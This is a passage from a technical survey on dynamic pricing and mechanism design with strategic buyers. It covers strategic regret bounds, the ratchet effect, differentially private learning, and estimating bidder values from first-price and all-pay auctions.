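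In the second algorithm, called Phased, the seller has a finite list of prices and divides time into phases of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In each phase it tries every price several times, then charges the one that earned the most in those trials for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie outside the trials, because the seller ignores its answers there. In a phase of L rounds, each price gets about L^α trials, where the seller chooses α between 0 and 1. Strategic regret is of the order of

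T^α + T_γ^(1/α),

up to logarithmic factors. Longer trials cost the seller more revenue, but they also force a lying buyer to give up more purchases.

The proof requires that the chance of a sale doesn't jump between nearby prices. If the buyer's value is often 0.701, the buyer loses almost nothing by refusing a price of 0.7, but these refusals may lead the seller to give up its best price.

The opening example is a single phase of this kind. Suppose the buyer has γ = 0.5. Refusing 0.7 in rounds 6 to 10 costs it about 0.0061 in discounted terms and gains it only 0.0010, because the low-price rounds come so much later. The buyer can lie at a lower cost by accepting 0.7 once and refusing it four times, since one sale at 0.7 earns the seller less than five at 0.2. Even this costs the buyer three times what it gains, so the buyer is honest and the seller earns 67.5.

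Lying is profitable when γ is above about 0.64. If the seller tried each price 50 times instead of five, the threshold would be about 0.95.

### Faster learning when the value is fixed

If the buyer's value never changes, the seller can do much better than Monotone. Mehryar Mohri and Andres Muñoz Medina proved in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that any algorithm that only lowers its price until the first sale can lose about √T, even when the buyer is honest. If the seller lowers the price from 1 to 1/2 in k steps, it may lose about k sales and then undercharge by about 1/k in each later round. Over T rounds, the total loss is about k + T/k, which is smallest when k is √T.

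Binary search needs far fewer refusals but is easy to exploit. A buyer with value 1 who refuses the opening price of 0.5 will never see a higher price.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina discourage lying by making the buyer lose more from each refusal. The seller uses Kleinberg and Leighton's search from below, but repeats any refused price for r rounds before moving on. A lying buyer has to give up r purchases, and the delay multiplies the value of the lower prices by γ^r.

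The number of repetitions, r, has to grow with log T, because even a small undercharge adds up over T rounds. Strategic regret is then of order T_γ log T · log log T. For a million rounds, a value of 0.8 and γ = 0.5, r = 20 gives a bound of about 103, compared with about 6,800 for Monotone. For γ = 0.99, the best r is about 1,200, which gives a bound of about 6,300, compared with about 320,000 for Monotone. To choose r, the seller needs to know an upper limit on γ.

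*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions with strategic buyer* (Drutsa, 2017) describes algorithms that remove the log T factor. For a fixed discount factor, their strategic regret grows like log log T, the best possible rate for posted prices even with honest buyers. The algorithms also work when the seller doesn't know how many rounds there will be.

A seller who doesn't know T has to give up the natural-looking rule of never charging more than a price the buyer has refused. Suppose the seller opens at 0.5 and drops to 0.25 after a refusal, and the buyer has value 0.51 and γ = 0.5. If the buyer accepts, prices never fall below 0.5, so it gains at most 0.02. If it refuses and then buys at 0.25, it gains at least 0.13. So it refuses, and the seller loses at least 0.01 in every later round. Repeating the refused price a fixed number of times only narrows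 the range of values for which this happens.

In Drutsa's main algorithm, the seller never offers a price below one the buyer has accepted, but may later try prices above one the buyer has refused. A lie therefore has only a temporary effect, and the number of repetitions does not need to grow with T. Because buyers may find these reversals confusing, Drutsa also designed an algorithm that never lowers its price and achieves the same rate.

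Delay is a more general way to discourage lies. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) showed in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that if the seller waits D rounds before using an answer, and gains are at most 1 per round, the buyer can gain at most γ^D/(1 − γ) by lying. For γ = 0.5 and a delay of 20 rounds, this is about two millionths. In their version of binary search, the seller tests one price, then charges a price safely below the buyer's value for many rounds before the next test.

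The same idea works when the buyer's value varies. If the revenue curve is smooth and rounded at the top, strategic regret is about √T + T_γ, up to logarithmic factors, so the buyer's patience adds to the ordinary regret from learning instead of multiplying it. The seller doesn't need to know γ, because it can run several copies of the algorithm with different delays and combine their results.

Zuo (2026) matched the lower bound in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* by having the seller offer a menu of options instead of a single price. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.75 and 0.85. It offers the item for certain at 0.755, or a 90% chance of getting the item for a payment of 0.675 whether or not the buyer gets it. A buyer whose value is above 0.8 prefers the first option, and one whose value is below 0.8 prefers the second. If the seller had tested a single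 price of 0.8, it would have earned nothing if the buyer refused. With the menu it earns at least 0.675 either way, so each test costs it less as it learns more. To discourage lies, the seller repeats the menu for many rounds and stops selling altogether if the buyer switches options.

The table gives the orders of growth for a buyer with a fixed value and geometric discounting.

| Procedure | Strategic regret |
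|---|---|
| Monotone | T_γ√T |
| Fast search with repeated refusals | T_γ log T · log log T |
| Search that revises refused prices | T_γ log T_γ · log log T |
| Binary search with delays | log T + T_γ log T_γ |
| Menu with two options | T_γ |

Zuo also proved that the lower bound of order T_γ applies to menus, so no menu can improve on this rate. Learning the buyer's value from its choices is equivalent to asking for it at the start. The seller can replace any adaptive menu with a truthful mechanism in which the buyer reports its value once and the seller commits to a schedule of prices and quantities. The reverse is also possible, and neither change loses revenue. This result covers one buyer with a fixed value who may leave at any time.

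### When the seller can't commit

All of these algorithms require the seller to stick to its announced plan. In Monotone, a buyer who accepts 0.79 reveals that its value is at least 0.79, and the seller would then like to raise the price. If the buyer expects this, it has much less reason to accept.

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the near-universal practice of basing an enterprise's future targets partly on its current performance, so that a manager who does well this year gets a harder target next year. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyse the case where the planner can't promise how it will revise the targets, which they argue is the realistic one.

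In their model, a planner pays a firm a bonus for each unit of output over two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner offers a higher bonus when it thinks low productivity is more likely, and a productive firm then earns more. A productive firm therefore gains by producing less in the first period to pass for an unproductive one, which is called the ratchet effect. The planner may respond by offering a higher bonus in the first period than it would in a one-period relationship, in effect paying the firm to reveal its productivity.

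A sale over two periods shows how much the seller can lose. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 otherwise, and neither side discounts. A seller who can commit charges 0.8 in both periods and earns 0.96 on average. Without commitment, the seller would drop its price to 0.4 if a refusal convinced it that the value was low. A buyer with value 0.8 could then refuse in the first period and gain 0.4 in the second. This buyer will always accept at once only if the first price is 0.4 or less, and a buyer with value 0.4 would accept that price too. The seller does best by charging 0.4 and then 0.8, which earns 0.88 on average. Both kinds of buyer accept the first offer, so the seller learns nothing about the buyer's value from it.

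Laffont and Tirole (1988) found the same difficulty in a two-period contracting model where the agent's effort is also hidden. Whatever scheme the principal offers in the first period, there is no equilibrium in which all agents reveal their ability.

With many periods, the prediction is worse for the seller. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, trace the standard model of repeated sales without commitment to Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole (1988). Later work on this model found an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away in every period, if the buyer's possible values go down to zero and both sides have a discount factor δ of at least 1/2. A buyer who values each item at v and expects free items from tomorrow on values those future items at δv/(1 − δ), which is at least v when δ ≥ 1/2, so the buyer refuses any positive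 price today.

Real buyers may not all be this sophisticated, so Patel and colleagues added naive buyers, who accept any price below their value. This lowers the seller's revenue in a two-period market where nearly all buyers are sophisticated. A refusal may now come from a naive buyer who really has a low value, so the seller finds refusals more convincing, and sophisticated buyers therefore refuse more often.

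Over an infinite horizon, the presence of naive buyers rules out the equilibrium with free items. In equilibria that meet two mild conditions, the seller earns at least a constant fraction of what it could earn with commitment, as long as δ is not too close to 1. This holds however few naive buyers there are. The guarantee does not cover every equilibrium, so it shows that the bleak prediction is fragile but does not refute it. Buyers may also use their own learning algorithms, in which case they fit neither the naive nor the sophisticated type.

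### When the buyer is as patient as the seller

The positive results also depend on the buyer being less patient than the seller. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) studies the case where the buyer is at least as patient as the seller. The seller can commit and knows the distribution of values, but not the buyer's own value, which is fixed.

If the buyer and the seller discount equally, the seller can do no better than to charge the best one-round price in every round, even by adjusting the price to the buyer's answers.

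If the buyer is more patient than the seller, the seller should ask for all the money at the start. Suppose the buyer's value v for the item is uniform on [0,1], and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller. Receiving the item in every round is worth 10v to the buyer, so the seller charges 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. This earns 2.5 on average, twice as much as charging 0.5 in every round. The gain comes from the difference in patience, not from learning, and the buyer has to trust the seller to keep supplying the item.

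Learning raises the seller's revenue only when the buyer is less patient than the seller. In the extreme case, the buyer ignores the future. With two rounds, uniform values and a seller who doesn't discount, the seller can then open at 4/7, keep that price after a sale and drop to 2/7 after a refusal. This earns 0.571, compared with 0.5 from charging 1/2 twice. For buyers with some patience, Vanunts and Drutsa had to find the best prices numerically.

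Buyers can be more patient than their daily discount rate suggests, because the theory measures patience in rounds, not days. An advertiser that discounts the future by 1% a day has a horizon of about 100 rounds if it buys once a day and about 100,000 rounds if it buys 1,000 times a day. In the second case, the lower bound on the seller's loss over a year is about 8,100 times the highest possible value of one advertisement. Trading more often gives the seller more data but lengthens the buyer's horizon in the same proportion, so the bound stays the same as a share of the total value at stake.

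## How can a designer learn from reports and keep them truthful?

A seller who faces one recurring buyer can discourage lies only by making the buyer lose something when it lies. With many agents, the seller can also limit how much each one gains by lying. It can set each agent's terms without using that agent's reports, collect so many reports that one hardly matters, add noise to what it learns, or ignore most rounds.

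### Using only other agents' reports

In the random-sampling auction described earlier, the seller randomly splits the bidders into two groups and offers each group the price that would have earned the most from the other group. Suppose the seller has unlimited copies of a film, and eight bidders value a copy at 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2.

With so few bidders, the seller can lose a lot. Suppose the bidders with values 10, 9, 4 and 3 form the first group. The best price is 9 for the first group and 5 for the second. The seller therefore offers 5 to the first group, where two bidders buy, and 9 to the second, where nobody does. The seller earns 10, but would have earned 28 by charging everyone 7. In a large market with a known upper limit on values, the two groups resemble each other, so this loss shrinks.

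The groups also pay different prices, which bidders may consider unfair. In the example, the bidder with value 8 gets no copy, while two others pay 5.

A seller who holds many auctions can apply the same idea to past bids. In *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021) study repeated second-price auctions like those for online advertising. If the seller keeps updating one common reserve price from past bids, buyers bid below their true values, which can reduce revenue. With at least two buyers, the seller can instead set each buyer's reserve using only the other buyers' past bids. They show that this earns nearly the optimal revenue.

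A buyer might still bid above her value in early rounds to raise a rival's reserve. Suppose Ann does this to Bob. If the item goes to Ann whenever Bob misses his reserve, she can gain from the lie. The seller can prevent this by letting only the highest bidder win, and only if that bidder meets its own reserve, so that Bob's reserve makes no difference to Ann.

Personalized reserves work well only if the buyers have similar distributions. If Ann's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2], Bob's bids give Ann a reserve of 1, so she never wins. Ann's bids give Bob a reserve of 1/2. The auction then earns about 0.417, the same as with no reserves, while the best common reserve would earn 0.557.

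### Relying on numbers

A common reserve treats bidders equally, but every bid then influences the price its own bidder will face. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, by Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), measures how large this influence is. Suppose a bidder submits m of the N bids from which the seller calculates a price. The incentive-awareness measure is the largest fraction by which the bidder can lower the price:

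1 − (lowest price the bidder can bring about) / (price if the bidder is truthful).

Deng and colleagues take the worst case over the bidder's own values and the average over everyone else's. A small result means that a bidder who doesn't know the other bids can expect to gain little by lying.

For example, suppose each of 100 bidders has a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller uses ERM, choosing the lower price in a tie. A price of 1 earns 100, so the seller chooses 2 only if at least 51 bidders bid 2. A bidder with value 2 can therefore change the price only if exactly 50 of the other 99 bid 2. This happens with probability about 8%, and bidding 1 then halves the price, so the measure is about 4%. With 10,000 bidders it is about 0.4%.

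For guarded ERM, which ignores prices that too few bids support, Deng and colleagues proved these upper bounds, up to a constant factor:

- MHR distributions: m · log³N / √N
- Values between 1 and D: D^(8/3) · m^(2/3) · log²N / N^(1/3)

Both bounds require m to be small compared with √N. They also apply when several bidders collude, as long as the colluders submit at most m bids in total. For bounded values, the true rate lies between N^(−1/3) and N^(−1/2), the rate in the example.

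Deng and colleagues use the measure to analyse a two-phase auction:

1. In the first phase, the seller runs a truthful auction that needs no knowledge of the distribution, such as a second-price auction without a reserve.
2. It applies guarded ERM to all the bids from this phase and obtains one reserve price.
3. It uses this reserve in every remaining auction and never changes it.

Bidders have no reason to lie in the second phase, because their bids no longer affect the reserve. A bidder who lies in the first phase gains at most the reduction in the reserve in each later auction it enters. If values are at most D and the bidder enters m₂ later auctions, its expected gain is at most m₂ · D times the measure.

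The auction is only approximately truthful. Suppose the seller collects 10,000 bids in two-bidder auctions, with the same values of 1 and 2. A bidder with value 2 loses nothing by bidding 1.01 in the first phase, because it still beats a rival with value 1 and would gain nothing by beating a rival with value 2. If it later faces five posted prices, underbidding earns it up to 0.04 more on average. Deng and colleagues assume that bidders ignore gains this small and bid truthfully.

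A longer first phase reduces errors in the reserve but puts more revenue at risk. If the first phase takes up T₁ of T auctions, the seller may lose a share T₁/T of its revenue during that phase, plus about 1/√T₁ from errors in the reserve. The two losses are equal when T₁ is T^(2/3). With a million auctions, that is a first phase of 10,000 auctions and a loss of about 1% from each source.

But their bounds on lying require a much longer first phase. For values between 1 and D, the number of first-phase bids must be well above D^11 times the fifth power of the number of auctions each bidder enters. If D is 10 and each bidder enters two auctions, that threshold is 3.2 trillion bids, before logarithmic factors. The MHR bound also requires a lot of data, because log³N/√N does not fall below 0.1 until N is about 17 billion. Since the measure was only 0.4% with 10,000 bids in the example, the bounds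 probably overstate how much data a typical seller needs, but they don't show that a realistic first phase is enough.

Deng and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for all regular distributions. With a very heavy tail, the best price may depend on a few high bids. If the guard against manipulation is strict enough to discard these bids, the seller loses revenue, but loosening it lets a few bidders control the price.

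Competition can deter bidders from underbidding to keep a common reserve low, even when there are few of them, if the seller has little to learn. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) considers items that are either all of high value or all of low value, where the seller doesn't know which. The reserve starts at one level and rises permanently once anyone bids above a threshold. A bidder who stays below the threshold may lose to a rival, and another bidder may trigger the increase anyway. In the paper's numerical examples, the seller earns up to 23% more than with the best fixed reserve, but the gain is insignificant when the high and low distributions are close.

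### Adding noise

The seller can also reduce the influence of each report by making its own choices partly random. Differential privacy, a concept from data protection, puts a limit on this influence. Take two data sets that differ in one person's entry. A random procedure is η-differentially private if, for every set A of possible results,

Pr(result in A with the first data set) ≤ e^η · Pr(result in A with the second).

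If η is 0.01, changing one report can raise the chance of an outcome from 20% to at most about 20.2%. An agent whose payoff is never negative can therefore increase its expected payoff from the next decision by at most about 1% by changing its report.

Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, already has this property in each round. It chooses each price with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is the revenue that price would have earned on the past bids. If no sale can earn more than 1, one bid changes each R by at most 1, so the choice is 2η-private.

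Suppose Hedge uses η = 0.01 and is currently equally likely to charge 0.2 or 0.7. A buyer with value 0.8 considers bidding 0.3. Bidding 0.3 gives it a 1/2 chance of missing a purchase at 0.7 that would have gained it 0.1, so it loses 0.05 on average. The lie also lowers R for the price 0.7 by 0.7, which reduces the probability of that price by less than 0.2 percentage points. The buyer then gains less than 0.0009 in each later round it joins, so it would have to return more than 57 times to profit.

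If the buyer can predict that today's price will be 0.2, the lie is free, because it still gets the item. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, solve this by having the seller occasionally draw the price at random. If the seller does so with probability λ, uniformly on [0,1], a buyer with value v who bids b loses on average

λ(v − b)²/2,

because it misses a good purchase, or makes a bad one, whenever the price falls between b and v. If the lie can gain at most g later, a rational buyer stays within √(2g/λ) of its value. For g = 0.0001 and λ = 0.05, that is about 0.06. The bids are not exactly truthful, but they are close enough to learn from.

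Huang, Liu and Wang also point out that privacy alone does not limit the later gain g. Privacy limits the effect of one bid when all other bids stay the same, but in a repeated auction a bid changes the next price, other bidders may respond to that price, and their new bids change later prices. Huang, Liu and Wang add noise to running totals of past revenue in a way that gives a slightly stronger guarantee than differential privacy, and show that this guarantee is enough to limit the whole chain of reactions.

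With one bidder per round, the seller's regret is about T^(3/4), or roughly 32,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds for any sequence of values, provided that bidders either discount the future or appear in only a small share of the rounds, and that they don't see what happens in rounds they skip.

When many bidders compete in the same round, a bid also affects who else wins and what they pay, so the seller has to add noise to the auction itself. The guarantee then requires at least roughly √n/α³ copies of the item per round, where n is the number of bidders and α is the share of revenue the seller is willing to lose. Competition matters only when there are fewer copies than bidders, so α = 0.1 requires more than a million bidders per round, ignoring constants.

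*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, by Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues (2019), uses private learning to approximate Myerson's optimal auction instead of a single reserve price. They use the term strategic overfitting for bidders exploiting the seller's attempt to fit its auction to their bids. In their equilibrium, bidders bid close to their true values, given their beliefs about the distribution. Deng and colleagues note that this guarantee covers a bidder who lies only in the current round, while their own also covers one who plans a series of lies.

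### Exact truthfulness and problems without money

These methods apply only to auctions and do not rule out small lies. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) removes both limits when types are discrete, such as values in whole cents. In each round, the designer announces a lottery that uses the mechanism Hedge recommends with probability 1 − λ, and a commitment mechanism, included only to punish lies, with probability λ. Let β be the smallest loss from any lie under the commitment mechanism.

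Let L be the agent's discounted horizon or the number of rounds in which it takes part, whichever is smaller. If the learning algorithm is η-private in each round, truth-telling is an equilibrium when

λβ ≥ 4ηL.

The left side is what an agent loses today by lying, and the right side is an upper bound on what the agent can gain later from that lie. For L = 100, β = 0.1 and η = 0.00001, the designer must use the commitment mechanism in 4% of rounds.

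The proof works backwards from the last round, where an agent has no future to influence and so tells the truth. In the round before, the agent knows that everyone will be truthful in the last round whatever happens now. Its report can therefore affect the future only through the learning algorithm, and privacy limits that effect. The same argument applies to each earlier round. Because the other agents do not react to the report, Huh and Kandasamy need privacy only for each round's choice, not for the whole sequence of choices. Truth-telling remains an equilibrium even if everyone can see all past reports.

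The designer's regret is of the order of

(log K + 1/β) · √(LT)

when it chooses among K mechanisms. Since K enters only through its logarithm, the designer can learn several reserve prices at once.

The method also works without payments. For example, a town might use the addresses residents reported on earlier days to decide where to put two mobile clinics each day. A resident could exaggerate how far out they live to draw a clinic closer. To punish such lies, the town could occasionally place the clinics at random and admit each resident only to the one nearest the address they gave. Designing a good punishment is harder in some problems. With continuous types, β is zero because a tiny lie leaves the liar almost no worse off.

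### Learning from few rounds

In all these results, the designer relies on agents to play a particular equilibrium or to ignore small gains. The Sparse Update Mechanism, from the 2025 paper on pricing with features by Huh and Kandasamy (revised in November 2026), has a guarantee that covers every Nash equilibrium among the buyers. In each round, the seller does the following:

1. With probability ε, it chooses a random price. Otherwise it uses the pricing rule that its learning algorithm recommends.
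2. The buyer submits a sealed bid without knowing the price, and buys if the bid is at least the price.
3. The seller secretly tosses a biased coin. With probability ρ it passes the bid to the learning algorithm, and otherwise it never uses the bid again.

Random prices make large lies costly, as before. The coin limits the benefit, because a lie can affect later prices only with probability ρ. If γ is the highest discount factor among the buyers, a lie gains at most 2ργ/(1 − γ) in later rounds, relative to the value of a gain today. The seller sets

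ρ = (1 − γ)ε³/(2048γ),

or 1 if this is larger, which keeps every equilibrium bid within ε/4 of the true value.

To see why this holds in every equilibrium, suppose a buyer's bid is far from its value. The buyer could instead bid truthfully and then behave as though it had made the original bid. If the seller discards the bid, later play is unchanged, because the other buyers never see it. The buyer therefore gains today and risks a later loss only if the seller keeps the bid, which happens with probability ρ. The switch is profitable whether or not the other buyers are truthful, so the original strategy was not part of an equilibrium.

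The seller learns very slowly with these settings. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it uses about one round in 18 million. The constant 2048 comes from a worst-case proof, so a much larger ρ might work, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Strategic regret also includes a term proportional to εT, so for a fixed ε the average loss per round does not go to zero. The seller could reduce ε, but this increases the running time, which grows roughly like (T/ε) raised to a power of order 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that power is of order 100.

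The hardness result described earlier, for prices that are linear in features, explains the long running time. It relies on a known result about classification. Given examples labelled + or −, it is NP-hard to tell whether some linear rule classifies at least 7/8 of them correctly or no linear rule classifies more than 5/8 correctly. Huh and Kandasamy turn each example into a buyer, so that a higher price earns slightly more from buyers labelled + and a lower price earns slightly more from those labelled −. A seller who could price these buyers well could also solve the classification problem. The hardness result does not apply to a seller who only has to learn one price for everyone.

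### Learning what agents believe

In a second-price auction, a mistaken reserve price costs the seller money but does not make bidders lie. In other problems, the designer needs to know the distribution to make truth-telling worthwhile. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where a principal pays N agents to label images but cannot check the labels.

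In their example, each image shows a cat or a tiger with equal probability. Two agents each see the right animal 90% of the time, and looking at an image costs an agent 0.1. The principal pays each agent 1 if their labels agree and charges each 1 if they differ. If the second agent is honest, the first has these expected gains:

| First agent's behaviour | Chance of agreement | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
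| Looks and reports honestly | 82% | 0.54 |
| Guesses without looking | 50% | 0 |
| Looks and reports the opposite | 18% | −0.74 |

The principal is paying more than it needs to. With payments of 5/32 instead of 1, an honest agent earns exactly its cost of 0.1 on average. But this works only if the principal is right about the agents' accuracy. If the agents are right only 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of images and earn about 0.056 for work that costs 0.1, so they stop looking at the images. Payments of 1 would still have worked, so the extra money protects the principal if it overestimates the agents' accuracy.

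The principal in Han and colleagues' mechanism reduces this insurance as it learns. It first buys correct answers from an outside expert and rewards agents whose labels match them. It then uses past reports to estimate how likely each agent's label is to match another's, and chooses payments that keep honesty the best strategy for every distribution close to the estimate. It repeats this in periods that double in length, with a smaller margin for error each time.

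After t rounds, the estimate is off by about 1/√t, and the extra payment per agent is proportional to this error. Over T rounds and N agents, the principal overpays by a total of about N√T, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues proved that no mechanism that keeps agents honest with high probability can overpay by less than order N√T. The proof uses two distributions so similar that T rounds of reports cannot reliably distinguish them, yet the lowest payments that keep agents honest under one would not keep them honest under the other.

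In theory, the number of images that need an expert's answer grows only as log log T. In a simulation with three agents and a million images, about 100,000 still needed one. In all 1,000 runs, the payments made honesty the best choice for an agent whose colleagues were honest.

The result assumes that agents care only about the current round and so never lie to influence later payments, the problem that the other methods in this section address. Even then, honesty is best only if the other agents are honest. In the example, if both agents always answer "cat" without looking, they always agree and each gains 1, almost twice as much as from honest work.

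### What each method assumes

| Method | Patience | Market size | Behaviour of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sampling auction | Irrelevant in a single sale | Many bidders | Truthful whatever others do |
| Personalized reserves | Any | Two or more bidders with similar distributions | Truthful if others are |
| Two-phase auction | Any | Each bidder submits a tiny share of the bids | Nearly optimal to be truthful if others are |
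| Noisy learning with random prices | Impatient, unless each bidder appears rarely | Any if bidders are impatient | Close to truthful in equilibrium |
| Private learning with a commitment mechanism | Impatient, unless each agent appears rarely | Any if agents are impatient | Exactly truthful if others are |
| Sparse Update Mechanism | Discount factor below a known limit | Any | Close to truthful in every Nash equilibrium |
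| Adaptive payments for labels | Only the current round matters | Two or more agents | Truthful with high probability if others are |

Only personalized reserves can handle a buyer who takes part in every round and does not discount the future, and they work only if that buyer has a rival with similar values. A seller whose only buyer is this patient loses a constant share of its revenue.

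## Can a designer learn from auctions in which bids are not truthful?

The sellers discussed so far could mostly treat a bid as the bidder's value, or something close to it, but in many real auctions sellers can't. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* that this format is widespread in online advertising because it is simple and transparent. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders shade their bids, bidding below their value by an amount that depends on the competition they expect.

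### From bids back to values

Suppose a bidder with value v bids b. Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and g(b) the corresponding density. The bidder's expected gain is

(v − b) · G(b).

If it raises its bid slightly, it wins more often, at a rate of g(b), and each extra win is worth v − b. But it also pays more whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b). At the best bid the two effects are equal, so (v − b) · g(b) = G(b), or

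v = b + G(b)/g(b).

The right-hand side depends only on bids, so a seller with enough past bids can estimate G and g and work out the value behind each bid. The economists Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong developed this method in 2000.

For example, if two bidders' values are uniform on [0,1], each bids half its value in equilibrium. The rival's bid is then uniform on [0,1/2], so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula gives v = b + b = 2b, which is the bidder's true value. A seller who mistook these bids for values would set a reserve price of 1/4 instead of 1/2. In a second-price auction, that reserve earns 0.375 instead of 0.417.

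The method's weak point is its estimate of the density g. Suppose the seller has 1,000 bids from this auction and wants to know the value behind a bid of 0.3. About 600 bids lie below 0.3, give or take 15, so the seller knows G(0.3) to within about 3%. To estimate g, the seller might count the bids between 0.29 and 0.31. The expected count is 40, give or take 6, so the estimate of g is typically off by about 15%, and the inferred value of 0.6 is off by about 0.05. A wider window would reduce this noise but include bids where the density may be different.

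The distribution of values is harder still to recover, because the seller must estimate another density from these noisy inferred values. According to *Estimation of Auction Models with Shape Restrictions* (2019), the best possible error for the density of values shrinks only as T^(−2/7) with T auctions. Reducing this error tenfold takes more than 3,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. If the seller can describe the distribution with a few parameters, the error shrinks at the ordinary rate, as Aryal, Gabrielli and Vuong (2014) show in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models*, but that description may be wrong.

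Some sellers record only who won and at what price. If all k bidders are alike, the probability that the winning bid is below x is the k-th power of the probability that one bid is, so the seller can take the k-th root. Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Standard Auction Models*, solve the harder case in which bidders differ. Let Bᵢ(x) be the probability that bidder i bids at most x, H(x) the probability that the winning bid is at most x, and hᵢ(x) the density of winning bids that come from bidder i. Bidder i wins at x when it bids x and everyone else bids less, which implies that hᵢ(x)/H(x) is the rate at which the logarithm of Bᵢ rises at x. With bids between 0 and 1, adding up these rates from the top down gives

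Bᵢ(x) = exp(−∫ₓ¹ hᵢ(z)/H(z) dz).

The seller can then apply the inversion to the recovered bid distributions. But winning bids contain little information about low bids. With ten bidders whose bids are uniform on [0,1], the winning bid is below 0.1 only once in ten billion auctions. The number of auctions needed to learn the whole range therefore grows exponentially with the number of bidders. If the seller ignores prices that almost never occur, the number of auctions needed grows only logarithmically.

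### Estimating revenue without estimating values

A seller who wants to change its auction may not need to know each bidder's value, because errors in individual inferred values partly cancel in an average. For example, Andreyanov and Franguridi (2021), in *Nonparametric inference on counterfactuals in first-price auctions*, show that an estimate of the winner's expected value converges at the ordinary rate of n^(−1/2) with n bids, even though the estimate of each value converges more slowly.

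Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2017), in *Mechanism Redesign*, estimate the revenue of a new auction directly from the bids in an old one. They assume that bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, and they consider rank-based auctions, in which a bidder's chance of winning depends only on how its bid ranks among the others. In equilibrium, bidders with higher values bid more. So the seller knows, before seeing any bids, the chance x(q) that a bidder at quantile q wins, where q is the share of the population with lower values. If only the highest of n bidders wins, for example, x(q) = q^(n−1).

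The algebra is simplest in an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, as in a contest where every entrant puts in the work. A bidder who bids like someone at a slightly higher quantile improves its chance of winning at a rate of x′(q) and pays more at a rate of b′(q). In equilibrium the two balance, so

v(q) = b′(q)/x′(q).

Now consider a new auction in which a bidder at quantile q would win with probability y(q). To one bidder, this is equivalent to a random posted price that equals v(q) with density y′(q). A share 1 − q of bidders would accept that price, so revenue per bidder is the integral of (1 − q) · v(q) · y′(q). Substituting for v(q) gives

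∫ Z(q) b′(q) dq, where Z(q) = (1 − q) · y′(q)/x′(q).

This still contains the derivative of the bids, which is hard to estimate. Integration by parts moves the derivative to Z, which the seller knows exactly:

Z(1)b(1) − Z(0)b(0) − ∫ Z′(q) b(q) dq.

The seller sorts the old bids, multiplies each by a known weight and adds up the results. If the new auction is the same as the old one, Z(q) = 1 − q and the formula gives the average bid, which is the revenue per bidder when every bidder pays their bid.

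Suppose three bidders compete for two copies of an item in an all-pay auction, and the seller wants to know what it would earn by selling only one copy. Then Z(q) = q, and the one-copy auction's revenue per bidder is the highest possible bid minus the average bid in the two-copy auction. For values uniform on [0,1], these bids are 1/3 and 1/6, so the one-copy auction would earn 3 · (1/3 − 1/6) = 1/2. The two-copy auction also earns 3 · 1/6 = 1/2, so the seller could keep one copy without losing revenue.

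Some of the weights can be enormous. If the old auction hardly distinguishes between bidders at certain quantiles, x′ is close to zero there and Z may be very large. But those bidders also have little reason to outbid one another, so their bids are nearly equal and the seller can estimate them precisely. Because these effects largely cancel, the error depends only on the logarithm of the largest weight. Chawla and colleagues also round off the most extreme bids. With n bidders per auction, N bids in total and values of at most 1, they bound the average error by

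16n² · log N/√N

for any pair of rank-based all-pay auctions. Unlike the density estimate, this requires no choice of window. The constants are large, though, and for ten bidders the bound says nothing until the seller has about a billion bids.

The same approach works for first-price auctions, where the equation for v(q) has one more term. It does not apply directly to the generalized second-price auction that Google adopted for search advertising.

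### Testing a new auction on old bids

Internet companies usually compare two designs with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to design A or design B. Auctions don't fit this scheme because bidders bid before the split, as Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov (2016) point out in *A/B Testing of Auctions*. An advertiser submits one bid for a keyword, and the search engine then decides which auction to run. If auction B runs with probability ε, the bids are in equilibrium for the mixture of A and B, not for B alone.

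Ignoring this can give badly wrong answers. In a first-price auction with the same three bidders, suppose design A sells two copies and design B, which runs very rarely, sells one. The bidders expect two copies and bid accordingly. In the few rounds with one copy, the seller collects only the highest of these bids, about 0.29 on average, compared with 0.5 in the other rounds. Judging by this test, design B loses more than 40% of revenue. But if the seller switched to B permanently, bidders would compete harder and the seller would again earn 0.5. In an all-pay auction, the same comparison would never show a difference, because each bidder pays the same bid under either design.

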